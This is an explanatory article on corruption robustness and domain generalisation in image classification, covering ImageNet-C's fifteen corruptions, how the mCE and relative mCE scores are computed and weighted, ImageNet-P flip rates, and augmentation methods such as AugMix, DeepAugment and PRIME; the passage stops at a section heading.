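# ImageNet-C and domain generalisation benchmarks: what robustness leaderboards measure and what they miss

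## What are corruption robustness and domain generalisation?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Corruption robustness is its ability to keep giving the right label when blur, noise, bad weather or compression has degraded the image. Domain generalisation is its ability to classify kinds of images that were not in its training data, such as sketches when it was trained only on photographs. Researchers measure both with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of labelled images with scoring rules. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best known benchmark, ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged photographs.

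Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, gave a photograph of a cat to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, which correctly labelled it "Persian cat". When they applied a small amount of Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, the output was "toy poodle". With a little random noise instead, it was "chow-chow". The label stayed correct under JPEG compression and reduced contrast.

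Dodge and Karam ran four networks on 10,000 images. All four lost accuracy quickly as blur or noise increased, while compression did harm only at very low quality settings. Near the top of the noise range, the networks averaged less than 20% correct on images that, in the researchers' judgement, people could still recognise easily. Borkar and Karam measured the effect of blur on two other networks in *DeepCorrect* (2017). Averaged over six strengths of blur, accuracy fell from 57% to 23% for one and from 69% to 38% for the other. Dodge and Karam later tested people alongside networks in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017). People recognised the distorted images better, even when the networks had received extra training on blurred or noisy images. At high levels of distortion, the networks' mistakes correlated only weakly with the human ones,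 so a person's sense of which images are hard is a poor guide to where a network will fail.

### ImageNet, and what a test set can vouch for

Most of this research builds on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in common use, which comes from an annual competition. This version has 1,000 classes, including 120 breeds of dog. The organisers gathered candidate images from Flickr and other search engines and paid crowd workers to confirm that each one showed the right object. When the organisers checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

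A learning procedure adjusts the model's parameters using a training set, which in ImageNet has 1,281,167 images. The model is then tested on images that the procedure never used, so it cannot score well by memorising the training images. ImageNet's test set has 100,000 images, but the organisers keep their labels hidden, so researchers mostly report results on a further 50,000 "validation" images, 50 per class. In the ImageNet literature, "validation set" and "test set" often mean the same thing. The usual score is top-1 error. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), which introduced VGG-16, defines this as the proportion of images that the model classifies incorrectly. Top-5 error counts a mistake only when the correct class is missing from the model's five best guesses.

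The standard reasoning about test error assumes that images $x$ and labels $y$ are drawn with fixed probabilities from some distribution $D$. Researchers can't measure a model's error over all of $D$, so they measure it on a sample and infer that the model will do about as well on future images *from $D$*. This inference is sound for a large sample. With 10,000 images, chance shifts the measured accuracy by at most about one percentage point, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the inference covers only $D$, and ImageNet's $D$ consists largely of clear photographs that people chose to upload and crowd workers then approved.

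Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, showed that even a small shift away from $D$ can lower accuracy substantially. They rebuilt the ImageNet test set using new Flickr images from a similar period, the original instructions to crowd workers and the same classes. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points across a broad range of models, and the best model on the original images fell from 83% to 72%. Years of tuning against the same 50,000 images does not seem to explain the drop, because the newest models should then have lost the most, and they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. The order of the models barely changed, so the old test set predicted which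 models were better, but it overstated their accuracy on new photographs collected in nearly the same way, without added blur or a switch to drawings.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives later. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) note in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that the literature has several names for this, including "dataset shift" and "domain drift". If $p(x,y)$ is the probability of an image $x$ and its label $y$ during training, and $q(x,y)$ is that probability later, a shift has occurred whenever $p$ and $q$ differ.

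Stated that broadly, the problem has no solution. The online textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case: the images stay exactly the same, but from tomorrow every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. Nothing in the images could reveal the change. Any useful claim about robustness therefore has to say which part of the distribution may move and which part stays put. The joint probability splits into factors in two ways,

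$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y),$$

and the standard types of shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) sets out in a table, each change one factor and hold its partner fixed.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs changes from $p(x)$ to $q(x)$, but the distribution of labels given an image, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The textbook's example is a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs in photographs and must now do so in cartoons, where a cat is still labelled "cat". Blurring a photograph is also a covariate shift, as long as enough of the object remains for the original label to be correct.

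In **label shift**, the classes become more or less common, while the appearance of each class stays the same. The change can be large in medical data. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 36 of 78 test cases at Duke University were malignant, against 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. A model that tended to predict "benign" in doubtful cases would have reasonable accuracy at Emory and very poor accuracy on the iCAD cases, even if tumours looked identical everywhere.

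**Concept shift** changes the labelling rule. The same fizzy drink has different names in different parts of the United States, so a label that is correct in one state is wrong in another. The problem is more serious in hospitals. *Causality matters in medical imaging* explains that centres may use slightly different grading scales, or that trainees may do the grading at one centre and senior radiologists at another, so the same scan could receive different labels. Someone has to reconcile the labels, because improving how a model handles images cannot fix the disagreement.

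In practice, several kinds of shift usually occur together. The patients at Emory were also younger on average than those at Duke, so the inputs differed as well as the share of malignant cases. Benchmarks that apply a known image-processing step to a fixed set of photographs isolate a change in the inputs, because the classes, their proportions and the labels stay the same.

Researchers call test data out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ in kind from the training data. Whether an image is OOD therefore depends on the training data. *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift* (Kilim, Olar and colleagues, 2022) notes, for example, that new medical images are often out of distribution "with respect to training data". Similarly, a picture of a foggy street is OOD for a model trained on sunny streets but not for one trained in a foggy city.

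### Corruption, adversarial and domain robustness

"Robustness" has at least three meanings in work on image classifiers, and a model can have one kind without the others. Hendrycks and Dietterich define two of them formally. Let $f$ be the classifier, so that $f(x)$ is the label it assigns to image $x$. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that $f(x)=y$ for an image drawn from $D$. Now let $C$ be a set of corruption functions, where each $c$ in $C$ takes an image and returns a damaged copy $c(x)$. Corruption robustness is

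$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big].$$

This is the share of images that the classifier still gets right after corruption $c$, averaged over corruptions, with each weighted by how often it occurs in the world. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of foggy images and 40% of blurred ones. If fog and blur are equally common, its corruption robustness is 60%. If fog is three times as common as blur, the same classifier's corruption robustness is 70%.

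Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a pattern of small changes to the pixels, and the budget $b$ limits its size, for instance by allowing no pixel to change by more than $b$. The quantity is the classifier's accuracy under the most damaging pattern within the budget. This formula applies the same pattern to every image. Research on adversarial attacks usually lets the attacker design a new pattern for each image, which can lower the accuracy further but not raise it. In both versions someone searches for changes that exploit this particular classifier, whereas fog and camera shake don't depend on which model will process the picture. Dodge and Karam explained that they studied blur and noise because a system in ordinary use is unlikely to encounter such carefully chosen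 noise.

A model can be robust to small, ordinary changes in an image and still be vulnerable to adversarial attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a model trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against such attacks that other researchers had already defeated. On sequences of images that changed slightly from frame to frame, through noise, blur, rotation and the like, the model's predictions flipped 41% less often than without the defence.

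Their paper gives no such formula for domain generalisation, which has a different set-up. Researchers collect images from several domains, or groups with a common origin or style, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or tissue slides from different hospitals. They train the model on some of the domains and test it on another, from which it has had no images, labelled or unlabelled. (If unlabelled images from the test domain are available beforehand, the task is domain adaptation.) You can picture this as a change in the mixture of domains, with the test domain making up none of the training data and all of the test data.

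Corruption benchmarks also make it easier to tell why a model's predictions change. A corruption function produces a damaged copy of each clean photograph, so any change in the model's prediction must come from the damage. A sketch of a dog has no matching photograph. It shows a different dog, perhaps in a different pose and without a background, so a drop in accuracy between photographs and sketches combines the effects of all these differences.

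### The models that recur

A few models recur in robustness studies. AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto built in 2012, made convolutional networks the standard tool for image classification. These networks slide small learned filters across the image in successive layers. ResNet-50, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015, is a 50-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that carry information past some of the layers. On undamaged ImageNet images, Hendrycks and Dietterich measured a top-1 error of 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50. Vision transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2020, cut the image into square patches and process each patch using information from all the others, a design that came from language models. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, pairs an image network with a text network and was trained on about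 400 million captioned images from the web. DINOv2, a family of vision transformers that Meta released in 2023, was trained on 142 million images without labels or captions.

Such models are usually trained in more than one round. Pretraining is the long first round, on a large, general collection of images. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters instead of random ones and continues training on a smaller set suited to the task, such as a few thousand labelled X-rays. CLIP can also classify images without fine-tuning, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short caption for each class, such as "a photo of a toucan", and the text network converts each caption into a list of numbers. The image network converts the picture into a list of the same length, and the model picks the class whose caption has the closest-matching numbers. CLIP needs no labelled training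 examples from ImageNet to classify ImageNet images this way.

A benchmark tests different things depending on what the model was trained on. Pencil sketches are out of distribution for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet's photographs. CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the web, which almost certainly include many sketches, so the same test may contain little that is new to it.

### Three claims that a score may support

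A reader may take a model's high score on a robustness benchmark as support for any of three claims, which need different amounts of evidence.

The most modest claim based on a good ImageNet-C score is that the model withstands the corruptions in the benchmark, such as its particular types of blur and fog, at the strengths tested. The score measures this directly, even if the developers trained the model on the same distortions.

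A stronger claim is that the model withstands corruptions it has never been tested on. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted their benchmark to support this claim. They say its goal is to evaluate models on novel corruptions, and that better results should indicate general gains in robustness because the test corruptions are numerous and diverse. They therefore discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do it to state this plainly. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough to protect it against other types.

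The most ambitious claim is that a model will work where it is deployed. Hendrycks and Dietterich also address deployment when they write that ImageNet-C shows which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. This claim depends on how often each corruption occurs, which their formula takes into account. However, the benchmark's main score gives equal weight to 15 corruption types that they regarded as common in natural images, however often a particular camera on a particular road would produce each one. A deployed system may also face label shift and concept shift, which ImageNet-C excludes by design because it uses corrupted photographs with fixed labels. The textbook chapter on distribution shift describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the same engine but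 failed badly in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had learned to recognise that texture.

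## How does ImageNet-C turn damaged images into one score?

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. This produces 75 damaged copies of every photograph, or 3.75 million test images, and each copy keeps the label of its original. A researcher runs a trained classifier on all of them, records its error rate for each combination of damage and strength, and reduces these rates to one number, the mean Corruption Error (mCE), where lower is better.

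### The fifteen corruptions

The corruptions come in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. The table lists what each corruption imitates. Its last column gives the error rate of AlexNet, a 2012 network, averaged over the five strengths. The scoring formula uses these error rates.

| Group | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | a photograph taken in low light | 88.6% |
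| Noise | Shot noise | grain, which arises because light arrives in discrete units | 89.4% |
| Noise | Impulse noise | coloured specks, which bit errors can cause | 92.3% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | a picture that is out of focus | 82.0% |
| Blur | Glass blur | a view through frosted glass | 82.6% |
| Blur | Motion blur | a camera moving quickly | 78.6% |
| Blur | Zoom blur | a camera moving rapidly towards the object | 79.8% |
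| Weather | Snow | falling snow that hides part of the scene | 86.7% |
| Weather | Frost | ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7% |
| Weather | Fog | fog that shrouds the object | 81.9% |
| Weather | Brightness | a change in daylight | 56.5% |
| Digital | Contrast | poor lighting | 85.3% |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | stretching or squeezing of small regions | 64.6% |
| Digital | Pixelation | enlargement of a low-resolution image | 71.8% |
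| Digital | JPEG compression | heavy file compression | 60.7% |

Most of the corruptions take only a few lines of code in the software library YAMLE, which includes an adapted version of the ImageNet-C program. For Gaussian noise, the program puts every colour value on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation is 0.08 at severity level 1 and rises to 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at levels 2 to 5. The program then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. At level 5, this changes nearly one in five values in a mid-grey area.

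The contrast corruption uses no random numbers. It computes the image's average colour and moves every pixel towards it, keeping 40% of each pixel's original difference from the average at level 1 and 5% at level 5.

For fog, the program generates a new cloudy pattern for each photograph with the diamond-square algorithm, a technique for drawing artificial landscapes. The algorithm sets the middle of a large square to the average of its corners plus a random amount, then repeats this on smaller and smaller squares with smaller and smaller random amounts. The program then adds the pattern to the photograph and scales the sum down to fit the normal range. If the brightest value in the photograph is 1, this scaling leaves the scene with 40% of its contrast at level 1 and 25% at level 5.

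A severity level is a position on one corruption's list of settings, and those settings also depend on image size. For quicker experiments, Hendrycks and Dietterich released smaller editions, including CIFAR-10-C, which has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel images, and Tiny ImageNet-C, which has 200 classes at 64 by 64. In YAMLE's code, Gaussian noise at level 5 has a standard deviation of 0.10 on a 32-pixel image, which falls between levels 1 and 2 on a full-size image. Level 5 noise is therefore much weaker on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C.

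### Stored files and recomputed images

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so each one has slight compression damage on top of its labelled corruption, such as Gaussian noise.

Saving the damaged images as JPEG files can change whether a method seems to work. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports results for Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, trained on images with added Gaussian noise. On Gaussian noise at level 5, the network was right 57% of the time when the noise was added in memory and the image was passed straight to it. On the released JPEG files it was right 10% of the time, although people can hardly see the difference between the two versions.

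Training on noise raised the network's average accuracy on Gaussian noise across all five levels from 40.3% to 67.5% when the researchers made the test images in memory. On the released files, which are compressed, the same training raised it only from 36.6% to 40.3%. The network had probably learned to handle the exact statistics of uncompressed noise, which compression changes.

Hendrycks and Dietterich say in the download notes that they strongly prefer researchers to use the stored JPEGs, so that everyone tests on identical images, but not everyone does. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, offers a program that rebuilds the corrupted images from the user's own copy of ImageNet. The program fixes the random numbers so that every user gets the same result, but one update changed the file encoding and the order of cropping and resizing. Two papers can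 therefore report ImageNet-C results for images with slightly different pixels. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) deals with this problem by treating corruptions applied in memory and corruptions saved on disk as separate tests.

### What a model may train on

Hendrycks and Dietterich propose that ImageNet-C be used only for testing, and that researchers who train on its 15 corruptions say so. Under their rules, researchers should train models on the ImageNet training set and may add any other training data. They may also crop and mirror the training images, as is usual, and use distortions outside the 15, such as uniform noise.

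The reason for the rule is that a model fitted directly to the test corruptions would look more robust than it is. But researchers still need some way to choose between versions of a method during development. For this purpose the benchmark has four extra corruptions, one for each group:

- speckle noise, which is stronger where the image is brighter;
- Gaussian blur;
- spatter, which imitates rain or mud on the lens;
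- saturate, which makes the colours stronger or weaker.

Researchers can tune their methods on these four and save the other 15 for the final test.

The rule leaves some room for interpretation, because uniform noise is not one of the 15 corruptions but closely resembles three of them. Researchers who declare an overlap must also decide how to score it. The noise study above left Gaussian noise out of its overall results because its models had trained on it. Yet in the tests in memory, the noise-trained network also gained almost 29 percentage points on shot noise and 28 on impulse noise, and both stayed in the average. The rule also doesn't limit additional training images, which might contain natural blur, fog or compression.

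### From 75 error rates to one number

Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The Corruption Error (CE) for one corruption adds up the classifier's errors at the five levels and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}.$$

The mCE is the plain average of the 15 Corruption Errors. Researchers usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A model that makes half as many errors as AlexNet on every corruption scores 50.

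Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often hides the object, while a change in brightness rarely does. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any other baseline would also work, including an imaginary one that is always wrong. With that baseline, the mCE would be the average error rate.

People often print the mCE with a percent sign, which makes it easy to mistake for an error rate. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but its average error rate on corrupted images is about 61%. You get this figure by multiplying each of its 15 Corruption Errors by AlexNet's error rate on the same corruption, then averaging the results. AlexNet's own average error rate is about 79%.

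The mCE depends heavily on how good a model was to begin with. A model that makes few mistakes on clean photographs has a head start on corrupted ones, even if corruption harms it badly. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second score, which first subtracts the clean error $E_{\mathrm{clean}}$:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}-E_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

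The relative mCE is the average of these 15 values. (The paper prints the formula without the inner brackets, but its published results only fit if you subtract the clean error at every severity level.)

The two scores can disagree about which model is better. Take Gaussian noise, where AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean images to an average of 88.6%, and suppose there are two models:

| | Clean error | Corrupted error | Corruption Error | Relative Corruption Error |
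|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 88.6% | 100 | 100 |
| Model A | 20% | 60% | 68 | 89 |
| Model B | 40% | 65% | 73 | 55 |

Model A's Corruption Error is 60/88.6, or about 68%, and model B's is 65/88.6, or about 73%, so A does better on this score. For the relative score, A's error rises by 40 points and B's by 25, while AlexNet's rises by 45.1. That gives A 40/45.1, or about 89%, and B 25/45.1, or about 55%, so B does much better.

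Someone who has to classify noisy photographs should choose A, which makes fewer mistakes on them. The relative score is useful for finding out whether a design or training method reduces the harm that corruption does. It is misleading on its own, because a useless model can do very well on it. A classifier that is wrong on 90% of clean images and 90% of noisy ones has a relative Corruption Error of zero.

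### How AlexNet's errors set the weights

Each corruption contributes one fifteenth of the mCE, but a percentage point of error doesn't count the same everywhere. Lowering a model's average error on corruption $c$ by one point lowers its mCE by

$$\frac{100}{15\times A_c},$$

where $A_c$ is AlexNet's average error on that corruption, in percent. The smaller $A_c$ is, the more a point is worth. Anyone can check the weights, because AlexNet's averages are public. OpenMMLab's source code for *mmcls.evaluation.metrics.corruption_error*, for example, lists them to six decimal places.

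AlexNet's error is lowest on brightness, at 56.5%, and highest on impulse noise, at 92.3%. Cutting a model's error on brightness by ten percentage points lowers its mCE by 1.18, while the same cut on impulse noise lowers it by only 0.72. The model would have to cut its impulse noise error by more than 16 points to get the same reduction in mCE as it gets from ten points on brightness.

This can reverse the order of two similar models. Suppose model X's error is 10 points lower than model Y's on brightness and 13 points higher on impulse noise, and they tie on everything else. X makes more mistakes overall, but its mCE is about 0.24 lower.

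One argument for this weighting is that it gives every corruption the same range of scores, from 100 for AlexNet to 0 for a perfect model, however hard the corruption is. Without the division, impulse noise would offer 92 points of possible improvement and brightness only 56. The drawback is that a percentage point of error affects the score most on some of the mildest corruptions, where results depend largely on ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50's error on brightened images is about 32%, and 24 of those points are errors it would make on clean images anyway.

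The weights are even more uneven in the relative score. AlexNet's error rises by 13 points under brightness and 49 under impulse noise, so each added point of error under brightness counts almost four times as much. A single corruption can therefore account for much of the result. SqueezeNet, a small network with roughly AlexNet's accuracy, has a relative mCE of 117.9, and nearly half of its 17.9-point gap from AlexNet comes from JPEG compression, where it scores 229.

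### What the first results showed

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a series of networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet images. Lower is better in every column.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 |
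| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4 | 84.6 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

The mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, but the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0, so corruption raised ResNet-50's error by slightly more than it raised AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich inferred that the newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images, and that corruption robustness "in itself has barely changed". The first draft of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), had already called the changes negligible.

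The uneven weights don't explain this result, which is similar when the error rates are simply averaged. Corruption then adds about 35 points to AlexNet's error and about 37 to ResNet-50's.

The decision to subtract clean error matters more. AlexNet gets only 56.5% of clean images right, so its error can't rise by more than 56.5 points, and on impulse noise it rises by nearly that much. ResNet-50 has 76 points to lose. By the published figures, AlexNet keeps about 37% of its correct answers under corruption and ResNet-50 keeps about 51%, which is real progress. The claim that robustness barely changed is therefore correct for the number of points lost, but the share of correct answers kept is also a reasonable way to describe the same data.

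The networks that came after ResNet improved on both mCE and relative mCE. A DenseNet passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block, and a ResNeXt splits each layer into parallel branches and adds up their results. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%), but its mCE is 3.3 points lower and its relative mCE is 12.2 points lower. Larger versions did better still, and ResNeXt-101 reached an mCE of 62.2. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggested that corruption robustness might be a better guide to future progress in how networks represent images than clean error is.

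The ImageNet-C paper also reports mixed results from attempts to improve ResNet-50 and similar networks. Fine-tuning ResNet-50 on images with evened-out local contrast lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 74.5. Two designs that process an image at several scales at once reached 73.6 and 73.3, despite slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50. Compact networks did worse. CondenseNet had an mCE of 80.8, and an even smaller version had 84.6.

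The most instructive failure was an attempt to remove noise from the images before classifying them. It raised the mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. The likely reason, according to Hendrycks and Dietterich, is that the filter also wiped fine detail from images without noise, and that this slight blurring cost more than the filter gained on the noisy ones. A benchmark made only of noise might have recorded the filter as an improvement. (Later training methods have brought ResNet-50's score down much further, to 53.6 on the authors' own list.)

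### ImageNet-P and unstable predictions

The same paper introduced a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, which tests whether a model's prediction stays the same when an image changes very slightly. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames made from one validation photograph. The main test has ten types of sequence, including two with noise and two with blur. In another type, the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. In others it rotates, tilts, changes size, gets brighter or has snow added.

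The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted label changes. If there are $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, and the label changes $k_i$ times in sequence $i$, it is

$$\mathrm{FP}=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m(n-1)}.$$

A sequence of 31 frames has 30 steps, so a model that changes its prediction three times has a flip probability of 10%. The frames in noise sequences don't build on one another, so a flip there means that the model labels a noisy frame differently from the clean image. Dividing the model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives the flip rate, and averaging this over the ten types gives the mean flip rate (mFR).

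ResNet-18 changed its prediction at 15.6% of steps when the picture only grew or shrank slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-50's mean flip rate was 58.0, so its predictions flipped a little over half as often as AlexNet's. ResNeXt-101's mean flip rate was 43.2.

The flip rate formula doesn't use the correct label, so a model that gives every image the same label would have a flip rate of zero. The flip rate therefore only makes sense alongside an accuracy score. It also ranks some models differently from the mCE. VGG-19 does worse than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 88.9 against 84.7, but its predictions are steadier on ImageNet-P, with a mean flip rate of 66.9 against 72.8. Designs that process several scales at once lowered the mCE but did not noticeably improve stability.

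## Do training methods that lower the score also help on new corruptions?

ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 after ordinary training. By 2021, researchers had lowered this to 51.3 through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. They did not change the network or add photographs to its training set. None of the methods in the table below applies the 15 test corruptions directly, so under the benchmark's rules a lower score counts as progress on corruptions the network has not seen. That conclusion is weaker if the altered training images look like the test corruptions.

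*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) reports the scores without PRIME, and *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) reports the two with PRIME.

| Training method for ResNet-50 | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 25.4% | 69.3 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 |
| PRIME | 23.0% | 57.5 |
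| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 24.5% | 51.3 |

Clean error hardly moves, so almost all of the improvement is in how the network copes with corruption. According to Modas and colleagues, ResNet-50 gets 38.1% of corrupted images right after ordinary training and 59.9% with DeepAugment and PRIME together. (A much larger network that trained first on about a billion Instagram images has a similar mCE, 51.7.)

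Differences of a few points in such a table mean little, because other details of training also affect the score. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) reports an mCE of 80.6 for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 68.4 with AugMix. The improvement is about the same as in the table, but both scores are higher. A better general training recipe can also produce much of the improvement. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 66.5, close to AugMix's score, for a ResNet-50 trained with modern optimisation and stronger augmentation but without the paper's own method.

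Stylized ImageNet, the oldest method in the table, uses a second network to repaint training photographs in the style of artworks. Repainting changes an object's texture but mostly preserves its shape, so texture is a less reliable guide to the label when a classifier trains on both versions. Among the single methods in the table, only Stylized ImageNet raises clean error.

### How AugMix works

AugMix blends several altered versions of each training image. It does this as follows:

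1. It builds three chains of simple operations. Each chain applies one to three operations, chosen at random from a list that includes rotation, shifting, posterising (which reduces the number of colour shades) and solarising (which inverts bright pixels). The strength is also random, so one rotation might be 2 degrees and another 15.
2. It draws three random weights $w_1, w_2, w_3$ that add up to one, and averages the outputs of the chains using these weights.
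3. It draws a random number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blends the average with the original image:

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}}).$$

4. It repeats the first three steps to make a second altered image, then gives the network the original and both altered versions.

A single long chain would also produce variety, but it can degrade an image until the object is hard to recognise. Averaging keeps the result closer to the original.

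AugMix also changes the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The usual loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises the network for giving the correct label a low probability. AugMix applies this to the original image only, and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the three versions differ:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};p_1;p_2).$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes for the original and the two altered images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To compute it, take the average prediction $M=(p_{\text{orig}}+p_1+p_2)/3$ and measure how far each prediction is from it:

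$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_y p(y)\log\big(p(y)/M(y)\big)$. If the three predictions are identical, the divergence is zero. If the network is certain of a different class for each version, the divergence is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, which is its maximum.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested these ingredients separately on CIFAR-10-C, the version with small images. A network had an error rate of 26.9% after ordinary training and 17.0% after training on images altered by random chains. Adding the consistency penalty lowered this to 14.7%. Mixing the chains without the penalty gave 13.1%, and the full method gave 11.2%. The random chains alone reduced the error rate by 9.9 points, compared with 15.7 for the full method.

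To respect the benchmark's rules, the AugMix team removed the operations that change contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur.

### DeepAugment and PRIME

DeepAugment distorts each training image by passing it through a neural network that outputs another image. It alters the network as it runs, for instance by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. The result is still recognisable, but its colours and textures change in ways that would be hard to program by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues used two such networks, one built to compress images and one to sharpen low-resolution images. They saved a distorted copy of the dataset from each and trained ResNet-50 on both copies and the originals. The mCE was 67.0 with only the compression network and 64.0 with only the sharpening network. Using both gave the 60.4 in the table.

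PRIME again uses simple mathematical operations, but chooses them from much wider families. Random filters change how strongly fine and coarse detail appears, smooth random warps move pixels around, and random curves replace each colour value with another. For each kind of operation, Modas and colleagues fix the average strength and the smoothness, then use the distribution with the highest entropy, which favours particular outcomes as little as possible within those limits. They chose the strengths by eye so that the images were heavily distorted but still recognisable. PRIME then chains and mixes the operations much as AugMix does. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, training with PRIME took 1.27 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.20 times for AugMix. DeepAugment is less convenient because its distorted images must be generated before training begins.

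### Training on a single corruption

Training a network on corrupted images is the most direct way to prepare it for corruption, but the benefit can be narrow, as the earlier blur example showed. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues add that training on blur can fail even when only the blur's settings change. They also cite Geirhos and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that networks trained on particular distortions often fail on others. AugMix attributes this to networks memorising the specific distortions in the training set.

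Some protection carries over, though. The Inception network described earlier, which had trained on Gaussian noise, also improved greatly on shot noise and impulse noise when the test images were uncompressed. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained ResNet-50 with speckle noise, one of the four extra corruptions outside the benchmark's main 15. The network's average Corruption Error on the three noise corruptions fell from 82 to 51, but its scores for zoom blur, fog and brightness did not change.

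Training with speckle noise lowered the mCE from 76.7 to 68.3, slightly better than the 69.3 for Stylized ImageNet, but nearly three quarters of the improvement came from the three noise corruptions. Someone who saw only the mCE could easily conclude that speckle noise had made the network more robust in general.

### Measuring the similarity between training and test

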